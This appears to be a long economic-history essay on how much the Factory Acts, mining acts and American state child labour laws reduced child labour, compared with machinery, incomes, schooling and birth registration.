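Senior found that almost all the owners he met supported the substance of the 1833 Act but were furious about the paperwork. They said a court could fine them because a child had stayed five minutes to tie a shoe, or because one of 80 children had come in half an hour late and the time-book did not show it. Horner challenged them to name a single such case. He wrote that owners had been taken to court for working children twelve hours while recording eight.

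The schooling requirement was easier to criticize, and Horner conceded most of the criticism. The House of Lords had struck out the part of the 1833 bill that would have provided schools, so the law required children to attend lessons that were often unavailable. Horner thought the children learned very little in nine cases out of ten. When he had 2,000 factory children of 13 and 14 examined, 1,067 could not read.

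Senior's most awkward evidence was the case of a mill owner who found a small boy working in one of his own coal mines. The boy explained that he was there until he was old enough for the factory. As with the partial ban in the earlier example, a child had ended up in work that the law did not cover, and in this case it was probably worse than factory work. Five years later Parliament barred boys under ten from working underground.

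Senior became notorious for arguing that if Parliament cut an hour from the working day, a mill's profit would disappear. Hardly any mill could run without workers under 18, so limiting their hours in practice limited the mill's. Senior imagined a mill with £80,000 invested in buildings and machines and £20,000 in materials and wages. It ran for 23 half-hours a day and made £115,000 worth of goods a year, so each half-hour of the day accounted for £5,000 a year. He reasoned that the first twenty half-hours only replaced the £100,000 of capital, the next one paid for wear and tear, and the last two produced the entire profit of £10,000.

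The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this an analytical blunder. A mill that closes an hour earlier also uses less cotton and coal. Senior's £20,000 was spent and recovered about every two months, which implies spending of about £100,000 a year on materials and wages. With an hour less work, output falls to £105,000. If materials and wages fall in proportion, to about £91,300, and wear and tear stays at £5,000, the profit is still about £8,700. If £30,000 of the spending was wages and the workers kept their full pay, the profit would be about £6,100. Losing an hour would therefore have reduced owners' profits, by an amount that depended on whether wages fell too.

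These sums assume that the last hour is as productive as the others. The Peel Web reproduces testimony from an employer who asked roughly 30 young women in his Manchester warehouse to work twelve hours instead of eleven. They got hardly any more done, and at thirteen hours they did less than before. He accepted that a steam engine does not tire, so the effect was probably smaller in a spinning mill.

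In 1837 Horner agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", and that workers would suffer first. Senior predicted that prices would rise and the mills would lose their foreign customers, who bought three-quarters of what they made, until English cotton manufacturing would be "mere matter of history". Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847. British mills used 280 million pounds of cotton a year when Senior wrote, by his figure, and more than a billion in 1860. World demand for cloth was growing fast, so the mills might have expanded even more with a longer day, but they kept the foreign customers that Senior had expected them to lose.

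## Why did child labour decline in British mills and mines?

Horner's prosecutions show that inspectors enforced the Factory Acts to some extent, but children may have left the mills for other reasons. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that they left mainly because machines improved and family incomes rose, and that the Acts at most sped up a decline that had already begun. Because the fines were so small, he reasoned, the law was only a light tax on hiring a child.

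### Machines, incomes and trained adults

Nardinelli argues that the steam engine was one of the machines that reduced child labour. Owners of remote water-powered mills struggled to find adult workers, while steam mills could be built in towns, where adults were easier to hire. He estimated that in 1835 children under 13 made up about 14% of the workers in steam-powered textile mills and 21% in water-powered ones.

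Those estimates also limit how much of the decline steam can explain. Children made up 15.9% of textile workers overall, which implies that about a quarter of the workforce was in water mills. If every water mill had switched to steam, children's share would have fallen only to 14%. Nardinelli deliberately used the smallest gap between water and steam mills that he found in local records. With the largest gap, where water mills employed three times the proportion of children that steam mills did, a complete switch would have cut the share to about 10%, and the switch took decades.

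Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, doubts that steam mattered much. He compared 63 English towns that together had about 85% of the country's cotton workers in 1838. After he allowed for the size of each town's cotton industry, its population and its other factory jobs, the source of power made little difference to the mix of children, women and men employed. Towns with only water-powered mills employed fewer children relative to men.

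The other machine Nardinelli cites is the self-acting mule. On an ordinary spinning mule, a skilled man worked the moving carriage that drew out and twisted the threads, while children called piecers rejoined broken threads. The self-acting version moved the carriage by power and needed fewer children. Richard Roberts built a successful one in 1825, but Galbi points out that it became important only in the late 1830s, and it could not spin every grade of yarn until about 1885. It therefore can't explain a decline before 1833. Rising incomes are also a doubtful explanation for those years, because economic historians still dispute whether working families' incomes rose in the first third of the nineteenth century.

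Yet the share of young workers fell before any inspector arrived. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, "children" made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machines. By 1835, people under 18 were 43% of the workforce in 982 mills. Between the late 1810s and 1835, their share fell from 47% to 39% in Manchester, from 58% to 36% in Stockport and from 65% to 47% in Preston.

Galbi argues that child labour declined because the first generations of mill children grew up, so owners could hire adults who already knew the work. Factory work required people to turn up at fixed times and accept close supervision, and adults from farms and cottages were not used to either. In an 1833 government survey, 84% of the cotton mill managers who expressed a view preferred workers who had started "from infancy" to those who had started later. Around 1818, half of the mill workers in Manchester and Stockport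 had started before they were ten, and fewer than 8% had started at 21 or older. Contracts for families who moved north in the 1830s paid boys with two years of mill experience 18% more than inexperienced boys of the same age, and for girls the difference was 26%.

If Galbi is right, towns with a larger cotton industry should have had more of these adults and employed fewer children per man, and in 1838 they did. Given the industry's growth between 1818 and 1838, his estimates predict that children per man would fall by 18% in Manchester and 29% in Stockport. The actual falls were 45% and 58%, so his mechanism explains at most about half of the change. It also predicts a 39% fall in women per man in Stockport, where the actual fall was 7%.

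The number of young workers can also rise while their share of the workforce falls. By Galbi's figures, employment in Manchester's cotton mills grew by 4.9% a year between 1818 and 1835, so it more than doubled. Even with the share of workers under 18 down from 47% to 39%, the mills would have employed nearly twice as many of them in 1835 as in 1818.

People who think that governments merely take credit for improvements often cite this early decline. In *Quotation of the Day*, a post on the economics blog Café Hayek, DBx (2024) quotes Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge as saying that the number of children at work in Britain peaked in the 1830s, whereas Parliament passed the first enforceable law in 1847. DBx sees a general pattern in which prosperity starts an improvement, and the government then legislates and gets the credit. The argument depends on when enforcement began. Inspectors were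 taking owners to court under the 1833 Act by 1836, and if that counts as enforcement, the peak came just before it.

### When the inspectors arrived

Nardinelli's figures, which he took from the inspectors' reports, are awkward for his argument. In 1835 textile factories employed 56,000 children under 13, or 15.9% of the workforce. In 1838 they employed 33,000, or 7.9%. The inspectors began to enforce the 1833 Act only after the 1835 count, and the last age group came under its limits early in 1836. The percentages imply that total employment rose from about 352,000 to about 418,000 between the two counts. If the share of children had not changed, the mills would have employed about 66,000 of them in 1838, twice the number they reported.

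Neither new machines nor higher incomes could plausibly have halved children's share of the workforce in three years across cotton, wool, flax and silk. Galbi stresses the earlier decline but accepts that the Factory Acts may have contributed to the decline after 1835.

Child employment in the mills probably fell by less than the returns show, though. Nardinelli argues that owners had no reason to understate the number of children before the law took effect, since Parliament was less likely to restrict an industry that could not manage without them. After 1835 false age certificates became worthwhile, and if they were as common as Horner believed, many of the 12-year-olds missing from the returns may still have been working in the mills.

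The figures for later years don't fit any of the explanations well. Tuttle reports a series for cotton mills that S. J. Chapman compiled in 1904 from the inspectors' returns.

| Year | Under-13s as a share of cotton workers |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 4.7% |
| 1847 | 5.8% |
| 1850 | 4.6% |
| 1856 | 6.5% |
| 1867 | 8.8% |
| 1869 | 10.4% |
| 1870 | 9.6% |

Between 1850 and 1869 the share of children in the mill workforce more than doubled, even though inspectors stayed in place and machines improved. If better machines steadily pushed children out, the share should have fallen. Nardinelli argues that mills took on more half-timers to make up for the working hours the law had removed. The half-day system of 1844 had also made children easier to employ.

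Some of the rise may have come from more accurate records of age. From the summer of 1850, 13-year-olds had birth certificates, so parents would have found it harder to pass off a 12-year-old as 13. Some children previously recorded as 13 would then have been counted as under 13, although nobody knows how many.

Counting children also leaves out the change in their hours. If the under-13s of 1835 worked twelve hours a day, since nobody yet enforced the shorter limit, they did about 161 hours of work a day for every 100 cotton workers. In 1869, there were 10.4 half-timers for every 100 workers, and at six and a half hours each they did about 68. The share of children was only about a fifth lower than in 1835, but their hours of work per 100 workers had fallen by more than half. The law probably deserves most of the credit for the shorter hours, because the half-day followed the pattern Parliament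 had set, with school in the other half.

Families also responded to changes in the law. An Act of 1874 raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Nardinelli reports that many children started early to beat the deadline, so the Act caused a jump in child employment. Parents would have had little reason to rush if they had expected nobody to enforce the new limit.

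### Two mills and a census

All these figures rely on what owners told inspectors. You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, used the mills' own records instead. They found only two sets detailed enough to use, from Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills at Belper in Derbyshire. From 1844 the law required factories to keep a school attendance register for their half-timers and an age certificate for each child. The registers show who was working in the week of the census, 30 March 1851, and the certificates give parents' names and addresses. You and Tertzakian used these to look up each child in the census.

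The Strutts employed 174 half-timers that week, and You and Tertzakian found 153 of them in the census. The census listed 96 of them with a cotton job and the other 57 as scholars or with the occupation left blank. At Quarry Bank they found 31 of 34 children, 20 listed with a cotton job and 11 as scholars. The census therefore missed the factory work of 68 of the 184 children they found, or 37%, which You and Tertzakian round to a third.

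The workers missing from the census were mostly the younger ones. In the Booth family, for example, the census listed Charles, 14, and Lydia, 15, as cotton factory workers but Eliza, 12, and Mary, 9, as scholars, though the two younger girls worked half-time at the Strutt mills. Every enumerator with more than a handful of these children recorded jobs for at least some of them, so the omissions probably came from parents. You and Tertzakian suggest that parents regarded a small child's 1s 3d a week as a supplement, and that some were hiding that a child had started work below the legal age.

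You and Tertzakian then corrected the national totals. The uncorrected census implies that about 48,000 children aged 8 to 12 did textile work in England and Wales. Raising the cotton figure by half brings the total to 58,000, and raising the figures for every textile trade by half brings it to 72,000. Nardinelli's series has 56,000 in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838, so they conclude that child labour did not collapse after the 1833 Act. They also reject the claim that it was disappearing before the Act.

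The mills' records partly support them. Children under 13 made up 17.9% of the Strutt workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, while the inspectors' national figure was below 10%. The Strutt share fell to 11.5% by 1844. The number of children at the mills was fairly stable from 1845 to 1860 and fell most after that, when Chapman's cotton series was rising.

At Quarry Bank mill, new machines moved children from one room to another. By 1851 the mill used the throstle, an improved spinning frame that broke fewer threads than the old water frame, and the three rooms where it ran had 46 workers and no child half-timers. But the mill was producing more yarn, and other processes still needed children. Of its 36 half-timers, 16 wound yarn, 11 worked in the mule rooms and 9 in carding, where the machines had changed little since Arkwright's day. The mill had installed self-acting mules in 1838, but it still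 employed children in its mule rooms thirteen years later.

You and Tertzakian are right that child labour remained common in big mills, but their national comparison is weaker. The inspectors counted only factory workers, while the census asked households what each person did, so it also counted people who wound yarn or wove at home. Census figures that Tuttle reproduces from the Victorian social investigator Charles Booth show more than 1.1 million people in textiles and dyeing in 1851, even without men over 20. The inspectors' figures imply about 418,000 factory workers in 1838. Growth cannot explain the whole gap, so some of the 58,000 to 72,000 children were probably working at home. A later blog post, *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026), nonetheless refers to nearly 60,000 children in textile "factories".

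The two mills were also unusually large and well equipped. You and Tertzakian argue that size does not affect how parents filled in the census, which seems reasonable, and they treat Quarry Bank's proportion of children as an upper limit for the industry. But half-timers made up only about 9% of Quarry Bank's workers. If that was near the upper limit for cotton in 1851, the share had still fallen from 13.4% in 1835. The Strutt figures begin in 1838, so they cannot show whether the share dropped in the three years before. The 1833 Act probably removed some young children from the mills, though fewer than the inspectors' returns suggest.

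### Farms, workshops and pits

Cotton mills never employed most working children. The 1851 census recorded an occupation for about 15% of children aged 8 to 12 in England and Wales. Of these, nearly 30% were in farming, almost a quarter were in jobs such as domestic service and carrying messages, and only 7% were in cotton. Most parents had even less reason to report casual work than factory work. If the census missed two out of every three child workers outside textiles, which You and Tertzakian offer as an extreme case, the share of children working would be 33% instead of 15%.

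The economic historian Jane Humphries studied child workers through the autobiographies of working men. She describes an upsurge in child labour in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, in old trades as well as new factories, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (2012). She argues that the economy had moved to "a new equilibrium" with more and younger children at work. This resembles the trap in Basu and Van's model, where child labour and low adult pay sustain each other. The Independent's *Revealed* reports her estimate that early nineteenth-century England had more than a million child workers, about 350,000 of them aged seven to ten.

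Humphries gives several reasons why children worked, including fathers who could not reliably support their families, more children per adult, and early machines that suited cheap young workers. If the machines had been the main reason, employers should have bid up children's pay relative to men's. But in *Children's work and wages in Britain, 1280-1860*, she and Sara Horrell used payments to 3,873 children and found that children's pay had been falling behind that of unskilled men since the sixteenth century. This suggests that poverty, which made families send more children out to work, was at least as important as demand from employers. The autobiographies cover only men who went on to write about their lives, but they include farms and workshops, which inspectors knew nothing about.

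Coal mining is the best evidence that technology reduced child labour. Kirby (1995), in *Aspects of the employment of children in the British coal-mining industry*, argues that children left the pits because their work was no longer worth paying for. Most of them opened and shut ventilation doors or moved coal from the face to the shaft, and better ventilation and haulage made much of this work unnecessary. In 1841 children under 13 were 24.7% of workers in the small, primitive pits of West Yorkshire and 12.8% in Northumberland and north Durham, one of the most advanced coalfields. But the reported share was only 12.6% in Lancashire, where many pits were backward. Kirby warns that many owners guessed the figures and that the most primitive collieries were the least likely to reply, so the real difference between primitive and advanced coalfields may have been larger.

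Kirby calls the 1842 Mines Act "permissive legislation", meaning that it worked only where it suited someone. Hugh Tremenheere, the commissioner responsible for it, told owners in advance when he would visit, and seven years after the Act he admitted that he had never been down a mine. A Wigan agent heard of a colliery that illegally employed women underground and deducted fourpence a week from their wages to fund its fines. In Lancashire, magistrates excused a colliery owner because the offence had occurred without his knowledge, and four years later an explosion in the same pit killed two boys, aged nine and seven.

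In the north-east, by contrast, owners obeyed the age limit. There were fewer jobs for boys, and parents competed for them, so a father whose son had to wait until he was ten would complain if a neighbour's younger boy was hired. Kirby takes this as evidence that the law followed the technology. It also fits the middle view that a ban works best once demand for child workers has weakened, because neighbours then do much of the inspecting.

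The timing is harder for Kirby to explain. The share of male miners who were boys under 15 barely fell in the second decade of the Act, from 12.6% in 1851 to 12.1% in 1861, even though coal output was growing fast and pits were modernising. It then fell to 9.7% in 1871 and 5.9% in 1881.

### The schools

Child labour in textiles also fell late. The first two rows of the table come from Booth's figures, as reproduced by Tuttle, and the third comes from Kirby, who also used Booth.

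| Workers under 15 | 1851 | 1861 | 1871 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In textiles and dyeing | 241,500 | 196,400 | 198,300 | 141,500 |
| In mining | 38,700 | 45,600 | 44,000 | 30,900 |
| As a share of all employed males (boys only) | 6.36% | 6.35% | 5.57% | 3.96% |

Between 1871 and 1881 each of these figures fell by just under 30%. Spinning machines and colliery haulage had little in common, and separate laws covered mills and mines, so a shared cause is more likely. Possible causes include adult wages and compulsory schooling, which spread during that decade. Tuttle summarises a view that school laws came too late to matter. They came too late to explain any decline in the 1830s, but mining employed more children in 1861 than in 1851, and most of the fall in child labour across the whole economy came after 1870.

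In *New estimates on child labour and education in England and Wales (1870-1914)*, the historian Béatrice Robic tracked how many children of each age were enrolled in public elementary schools from year to year, worked out how many could have left for full-time jobs, and compared the result with the census. She calls the state's intervention "spasmodic, imperfect, and reluctant" but concludes that education policy was instrumental in ending child labour.

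Many children still worked at the end of the nineteenth century. Robic (2020), in *À bonne école ?*, reports that the 1901 census listed about 208,000 children aged 10 to 13 as working, or 8% of the age group. The education ministry counted about 75,000 half-timers, almost none of whom appeared in the census total. Together they make up roughly one child in nine. About 400,000 working-class children of that age were missing from the school registers, and some of those the census didn't list as working probably had jobs too. Hundreds of thousands more worked before or after school, including some boys in Liverpool who started milking cows at three in the morning.

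These numbers suggest that Basu and Van chose too early a date when they guessed that by 1900 the British economy could only have settled without child labour. Britain had been industrialising for more than a century and was one of the richest countries in the world, yet large numbers of parents still sent children of 11 and 12 to work when the law let them.

Economists can now also trace a law's effects on individual children. Milner (2026), in *The Long-term Effects of Child Labour Legislation*, studied the 1860 Mining Act, which made literacy or schooling a condition of underground work at 10 and 11. The Act reduced the earnings a family lost by keeping a boy in school, since he could not work underground without meeting this condition, and it gave him an immediate reason to learn to read. Milner finds that coal miners' children got more education as a result and, using census records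 linked across decades, that they were significantly more likely to have high-skill jobs as adults. An earlier version of the study, in Milner's *Essays on British labour markets during the Second Industrial Revolution*, used a triple difference, which adds another comparison to the method in the Northshire example to remove trends that the simpler method would mistake for the law's effect. The gains were largest in parishes where the mines later failed.

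Milner's result covers schooling and careers, so it does not show how many boys the Act kept out of the pits. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these laws only required what families were already doing. Mining had the same weak inspection that Kirby describes, yet the 1860 Act still changed the careers of miners' sons. One reason may be that a school certificate was easier to demand than proof of a boy's true age.

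### Did the Acts make owners buy machines?

A law that makes children more expensive to employ gives owners a reason to buy machines that need fewer of them. If the Factory Acts had this effect, they caused some of the decline in child labour that Nardinelli credits to technology.

The self-acting mule existed from 1825, but mill owners began to buy it in large numbers only in the late 1830s, as Quarry Bank did in 1838, soon after the inspectors began work. This timing is consistent with regulation having prompted the purchases, but it doesn't prove it, because a new machine often takes a decade or more to become reliable and cheap enough to spread.

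The wage books suggest the incentive was weak. At Quarry Bank in 1851, a half-timer earned 1s 3d a week, and a child starting full-time work at 13 earned 2s 6d. If the half-timer worked about 39 hours and the full-timer about 60, the half-timer cost roughly a quarter less per hour. The owner also had to arrange schooling and keep records, which reduced the saving. Even so, after 1844 mills could legally hire children cheaply for half-days, and the rising share of children in the cotton workforce after 1850 suggests that many owners did.

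You and Tertzakian found that large, advanced mills coped with the Acts best, because they could spread the cost of a school and a shift system over many children. The Acts may therefore have favoured machinery in another way, by shifting production from small, old-fashioned mills to bigger, better-equipped ones. The share of children in the remaining mills need not have fallen, and at the Strutt mills it was high for years. You and Tertzakian do not test whether small mills closed because of the Acts.

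Kirby argues that in coal mining, the falling usefulness of children mainly led to regulation, rather than the reverse. In his account, improvements in production and concern for safety had already made children less useful, which made it easier for Parliament to exclude them. Owners in the north-east had little to lose from an age limit, but those who worked seams 18 to 30 inches thick still wanted small boys to haul the coal, and they evaded the limit.

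One could test the idea by comparing inspectors' districts. Horner prosecuted owners in Lancashire far more readily than Stuart did in Scotland. If the law pushed owners towards machines, mills in Horner's district should have adopted self-acting mules sooner than Scottish mills that spun the same grades of yarn. You and Tertzakian are analysing the wage books of both mills alongside their production records, and hope to estimate how much each child produced as the machines changed.

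## Did child labour laws work in the United States?

The American states resemble Northshire and Southshire more closely than Britain does, because they passed their child labour laws one at a time. Massachusetts passed the first in 1837, barring factories from employing children under 15 who had not spent three months of the previous year at school. By 1900, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples, 24 states had a minimum age for factory work, usually around 14 in the Northeast and upper Midwest. Most southern states had none. Another 17 states passed a minimum age by 1910. Congress passed two national limits, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 1918 and 1922, and too few states ratified a constitutional amendment to allow one. The first national limit to survive was in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938.

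By then there was little child labour left to ban. About 16% of American children aged 10 to 13 worked in 1880 and about 3% in 1930. Among 14- and 15-year-olds the share fell from about 37% to 11%.

The state laws mainly covered factories and mines, but most working children were on farms. Whaples gives the share of boys and girls aged 10 to 15 who worked and the share of those workers in agriculture. Multiplying the two gives the share who worked on farms, which shows how much of the fall in child labour happened there.

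| Workers aged 10 to 15, as a share of all children of that age and sex | 1880 | 1930 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys on farms | 22.7% | 4.8% | 17.9 |
| Boys in other work | 9.8% | 1.6% | 8.2 |
| Girls on farms | 4.6% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Girls in other work | 7.6% | 1.1% | 6.5 |

Farm work accounts for nearly 60% of the total fall in child labour, so factory age limits can directly explain at most about 40%. Even that is an overestimate, because it includes every job outside farming, such as domestic service and selling newspapers.

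### Cotton, tractors and the census

Boys' farm work fell partly because farming declined, from 48% of the American workforce in 1880 to 25% in 1930. If it had shrunk only in proportion to farming, the share of boys doing farm work would have fallen from 22.7% to about 12%. The share actually fell to under 5%, so the families who stayed on farms must also have relied less on their sons.

The popular explanation for the decline in child labour is the tractor, but the dates don't fit well. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) shows that tractors were nearly absent from American farms in 1910 and spread rapidly only after the First World War. Fewer than 4% of farms had one in 1920, and about 17% had one in 1930. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that technology helped to move boys from the farm to the classroom. It cites a 1921 tractor advertisement that the psychologist Steven Pinker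 quotes in *Enlightenment Now*, which is weak evidence.

Tractors also went first to regions with fewer child farm workers. Nearly all the tractors built in the 1920s were fixed-tread models, which suited open grain fields better than rows of growing plants, and the early ones went mostly to the Wheat Belt. *Children in Agriculture* (McGill 1929), a report for the federal Children's Bureau, found that 84% of the 647,309 children whom the 1920 census counted in farm work lived in 12 southern states. Those states had 99% of the country's cotton acreage and 74% of its tobacco acreage, and most of the work on both crops was done by hand. Children of eight or younger were often experienced cotton pickers.

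Steckel and White credit the tractor with much of the fall in the number of people working on American farms, from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later. But tractors did not reach 80% of farms until 1960, so most of that effect came after child labour had collapsed.

Some of the recorded fall in child labour may come from changes in how and when the census was taken. Census figures show the number of children in farm work dropping by 55% between 1910 and 1920. The 1910 census took place in April, and the government told enumerators never to assume that a child had no occupation. The 1920 census took place in January, when there was almost no field work, and that instruction was gone. McGill compares the 1920 count of 1,955 child farm workers in Colorado with a sugar company representative's estimate that 6,800 children worked in the state's beet fields alone in the busy season.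 The 1930 census took place in April again and found few children at work, so the long decline is real, but its timing is uncertain.

In the cotton South, the demand for children's work mattered a great deal for schooling. The boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, spread across the region from the 1890s and pushed farmers into other crops. In Georgia, each 10% fall in cotton production raised Black children's school enrolment by 2% but had little effect on white enrolment, according to *From the Field to the Classroom* (2015). The shift away from cotton explains 30% of the narrowing of the Black-white enrolment gap from 1914 to 1929. In *Long-run Impacts of Agricultural Shocks on Educational Attainment*, Baker found that southern children, both Black and white, who were aged four to nine when the weevil arrived eventually got 0.25 to 0.35 more years of schooling.

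High cotton prices had the opposite effect. In 1919 cotton cost four times its pre-war average, and farm wages had more than doubled. School enrolment and attendance had been rising for years but fell in 1919 and 1920. Where a county's crop revenue doubled, farm children who were 11 to 14 at the time ended up with a quarter to half a year less schooling. For these families, the higher value of children's farm work evidently affected schooling more than the higher income did.

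Poverty was not the only reason that farm children worked. A tenant who paid the landlord with a share of the crop could take on only as much land as the family could work, so a family with more children could farm more acres. But McGill also describes an 11-year-old in Texas whose father was prosperous and owned 150 acres. The boy had missed 46 days of school for farm work and had finished only the second grade.

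Technology probably did more to reduce child labour by changing what people could earn off the farm. *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members* (Manacorda, 2003) describes how electric power and continuous production raised demand for skilled workers early in the twentieth century. In Iowa in 1915, each extra year of high school or college raised young men's earnings by about 12%, so keeping a child at school had become a good investment for families that could afford to wait.

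### Comparing 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds

Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tested the effect of factory age limits with census data from 1880, 1900 and 1910. She compared children just below the limit of 14 with those who had reached it, in states with and without the law, before and after it passed.

The invented counties show why she used the second age group. Suppose the falls of 12 points in Northshire and 6 in Southshire were for 13-year-olds, and that work among 14-year-olds, whom neither county restricted, fell by 9 points in Northshire and 5 in Southshire. Comparing only the 13-year-olds would suggest that the ban reduced work by 6 points. But work among 14-year-olds also fell by 4 points more in Northshire than in Southshire, even though the ban did not apply to them. Subtracting those 4 points leaves an estimated effect of 2 points.

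Moehling found that work among 13-year-olds fell in states that adopted a minimum working age of 14, but it also fell among 13-year-olds not covered by any limit. She concluded that the age limits contributed little to the long decline in child labour. Whaples reports that most economic historians think legislation was not the main cause. He suggests that states where child labour was already falling may have been the most willing to pass a largely symbolic law.

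Her method assumes that the ban did not affect 14-year-olds. If children whom the law kept in school at 13 stayed on at 14, the comparison would understate the law's effect. If employers replaced 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, it would overstate the effect. Neither possibility is easy to rule out. Her data also end in 1910, and Manacorda points out that she found a stronger effect after 1900 than before.

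Kaushik Basu, who built the child labour model with Van, thought her result showed that the laws were poorly enforced, not that they were futile. There is plenty of evidence of poor enforcement. Governors often chose factory inspectors for their political connections, and parents and employers lied to the inspectors, as in Lancashire. Florence Kelley, the chief factory inspector in Illinois, pursued offenders zealously but reported in 1895 that she could not stop illegal child labour from increasing. However, a law that achieved nothing because nobody enforced it still did not cause the decline.

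Technology and law can both reduce child labour within one industry. *Decline of Child Labor in the U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Canning Industry* (Brown, Christiansen and Philips, 1992) compared canneries across states with different laws, machines and incomes. It found that economic factors, especially new machinery that shifted demand towards adults, mattered more than the laws. But the laws did reduce the number of children in canneries with older technology. Machines had already replaced most children in the advanced plants, so the laws could have more effect in the others.

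Canning firms also fought for exemptions, arguing that fruit would rot if workers stopped on time, and some legislatures granted them. Kelley wrote in 1912 that one legislature had valued perishable vegetables above "perishable women and girls". In New York, Italian and Polish families left the cities each summer for the canneries, where any child old enough to snap the end off a bean could find work.

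In a VoxEU column, the economist Juan Manuel Puerta examines the laws' effects on industries rather than on children. He reports that child labour laws cut yearly growth by up to 2% in the industries most dependent on children, but by only 0.1% in the average industry. This suggests that the laws did constrain employers. It also explains the lobbying, since the few industries that bore most of the costs had a strong reason to seek exemptions, while most others lost little.

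### What the full census shows

Manacorda used the 1920 census to check whether the share of children at work jumped at the legal minimum age. In states with a minimum age of 14, almost no children under 14 had a recorded job. The share at work rose quickly from age 14, about twice as steeply as it rose from age 12 in states that allowed work at 12. By age 25, people were about equally likely to work whatever their state's limit had been. In many states a work permit also released a child from school, so the jump probably reflects both schooling laws and labour laws.

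Parents who were breaking the law had a reason to hide it from the census-taker, as they did in Derbyshire. Manacorda argues that such lying cannot be the whole explanation, because in states with higher age limits, teenagers above the limit worked more than teenagers of the same age elsewhere. Lying about 13-year-olds would not produce that difference. He describes this evidence as far from conclusive.

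He also found that the laws moved some work from one child to another. When more children in a household worked, their siblings were less likely to work and more likely to be at school, while the parents worked as much as before. The parents were apparently using one child's wages to keep another in school. If so, a law that stopped a 13-year-old from working may have sent a 15-year-old sister out to work. Lingwall (2014), in *An Economic History of Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws*, found a similar pattern between 1880 and 1920. School attendance laws made a child up to 5% less likely to work, but raised attendance across the family by less than the effect on each child would predict.

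Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used the complete censuses of 1880, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930 instead of samples, and found that both child labour laws and schooling laws had large effects on boys and girls. The laws reduced work most in the biggest cities, among children of immigrants, and among children whose parents worked in manufacturing and textiles. Their effects on rural white children and on Black children were mixed. Another version of the paper, *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, describes the effects on Black children as limited. That pattern fits laws aimed at factories, because most Black families lived in the rural South.

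The disagreement with Moehling arises partly because a small sample can easily miss an effect that exists only in cities. Suppose that 30% of a state's children live in cities, and a ban cuts child work there by 3 points but has no effect in the countryside. The state's average then falls by 0.9 points. A comparison like Moehling's combines eight groups (two ages, in two states, in two years). If one child in ten works and the sample has 1,000 children in each group, the typical chance error is about 2.7 points, three times the effect. With 100,000 children in each group, the error falls to about 0.3 points, small enough to detect the effect.

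The full count also lets economists study big cities separately. Manacorda writes that states enforced the laws more strictly in the 1910s than before, partly because public opinion had turned against child labour. So Moehling could be right that the laws did little before 1910, and Feigenbaum and Russo could also be right that they did a lot in big cities over the whole period.

Another reason, Lingwall suggests, may be that opposite regional effects cancelled out in the national average. He, Karen Clay and Mel Stephens estimated that a child labour law added almost a third of a year of schooling in the Northeast but reduced schooling by a tenth of a year in the Midwest. A law that permitted work at 14 may have encouraged Midwestern families to treat 14 as the normal age to leave school.

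But a bigger count does not correct errors in what parents told the census-takers. Taking the 1920 census in January also probably distorted the comparison between states, because it missed the most working children in the farming South, where the laws were weakest. Child work would therefore have seemed to fall fastest in the states with the least regulation, making strict laws look less effective than they were.

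### Proof of age

Horner had to enforce age limits without birth certificates. American states began registering births at different times, which makes it possible to measure how much certificates help. *Papers, please!* (Fagernäs 2014) compares children born before and after their state's registration law, using the censuses of 1910 to 1930.

Suppose a state banned work below 14 and began to register births in 1908. In 1920, the ban would have covered both 12-year-olds and 13-year-olds, but only the 12-year-olds would have had birth certificates. Stricter inspectors or a change in public opinion would have affected both ages. By comparing many states that began registration in different years, Fagernäs could separate the effect of having a birth certificate from the effect of being a year younger.

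She found that minimum-age laws were twice as effective at reducing under-age work for children born after the registration law, and that school attendance rose too. There is some evidence that registration also helped officials enforce schooling laws for younger children. Using the 1960 census, she estimated that registration raised completed education by about 0.1 years. An earlier version of the study, *Protection through Proof of Age*, reports that the effect on under-age work was stronger outside farming areas, where the age limits mostly applied.

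A tenth of a year is a small gain, but registering births cost little and states did it partly for other reasons. Lingwall found that birth registration was associated with about a fifth of a year more schooling for Black children in the South, a larger gain than Fagernäs found for the whole country, but with almost a fifth of a year less for white children in the West. Registration is unlikely to have kept children out of school, so other things affecting western states at the time, such as the First World War, may be distorting the western estimate.

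### Paying mothers instead

Some reformers thought it was unfair to take away a child's wage without replacing it. In a government survey of 1917–19, families with working children got an average of 23% of their income from the children's earnings. Kelley proposed pensions for widows, similar to scholarships, so that their children could stay at school until the legal working age. Between 1910 and 1920, forty states set up "mothers' pensions", which paid cash to poor mothers, usually widows.

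In Basu and Van's model, a large enough payment to parents would lead them to withdraw their children from work without any ban. But state pensions for widows did not measurably reduce child labour. Between the censuses of 1880 and 1900 and those of 1920 and 1930, work among white children of widows fell no faster in states with generous pension laws than in states with less generous ones or none. Across 455 counties in seven states, it also fell no faster in the counties that spent more per child.

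The comparison is imperfect because the states that later passed generous laws already had less child labour, so it had less room to fall. The programmes were also small. In New Jersey about 12% of widows' households with children received a pension, and in Pennsylvania about 5%. Even if a pension had halved the chance that a child worked, covering 12% of households would have cut work among all widows' children by only about 6%. In twelve cities the average grant fell short of a family's estimated living costs by 25% to 76%, so mothers who received one often still needed their children's wages.

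Most states did not require children whose mothers received pensions to attend school or stop working. New Jersey required attendance but had only eight part-time investigators in 1918. Pennsylvania checked school reports carefully, but child labour fell no faster in its counties with generous pensions. The pensions probably helped families, though. Boys whose mothers got one completed about a third of a year more schooling and lived a year longer than boys whose mothers had applied and been rejected.

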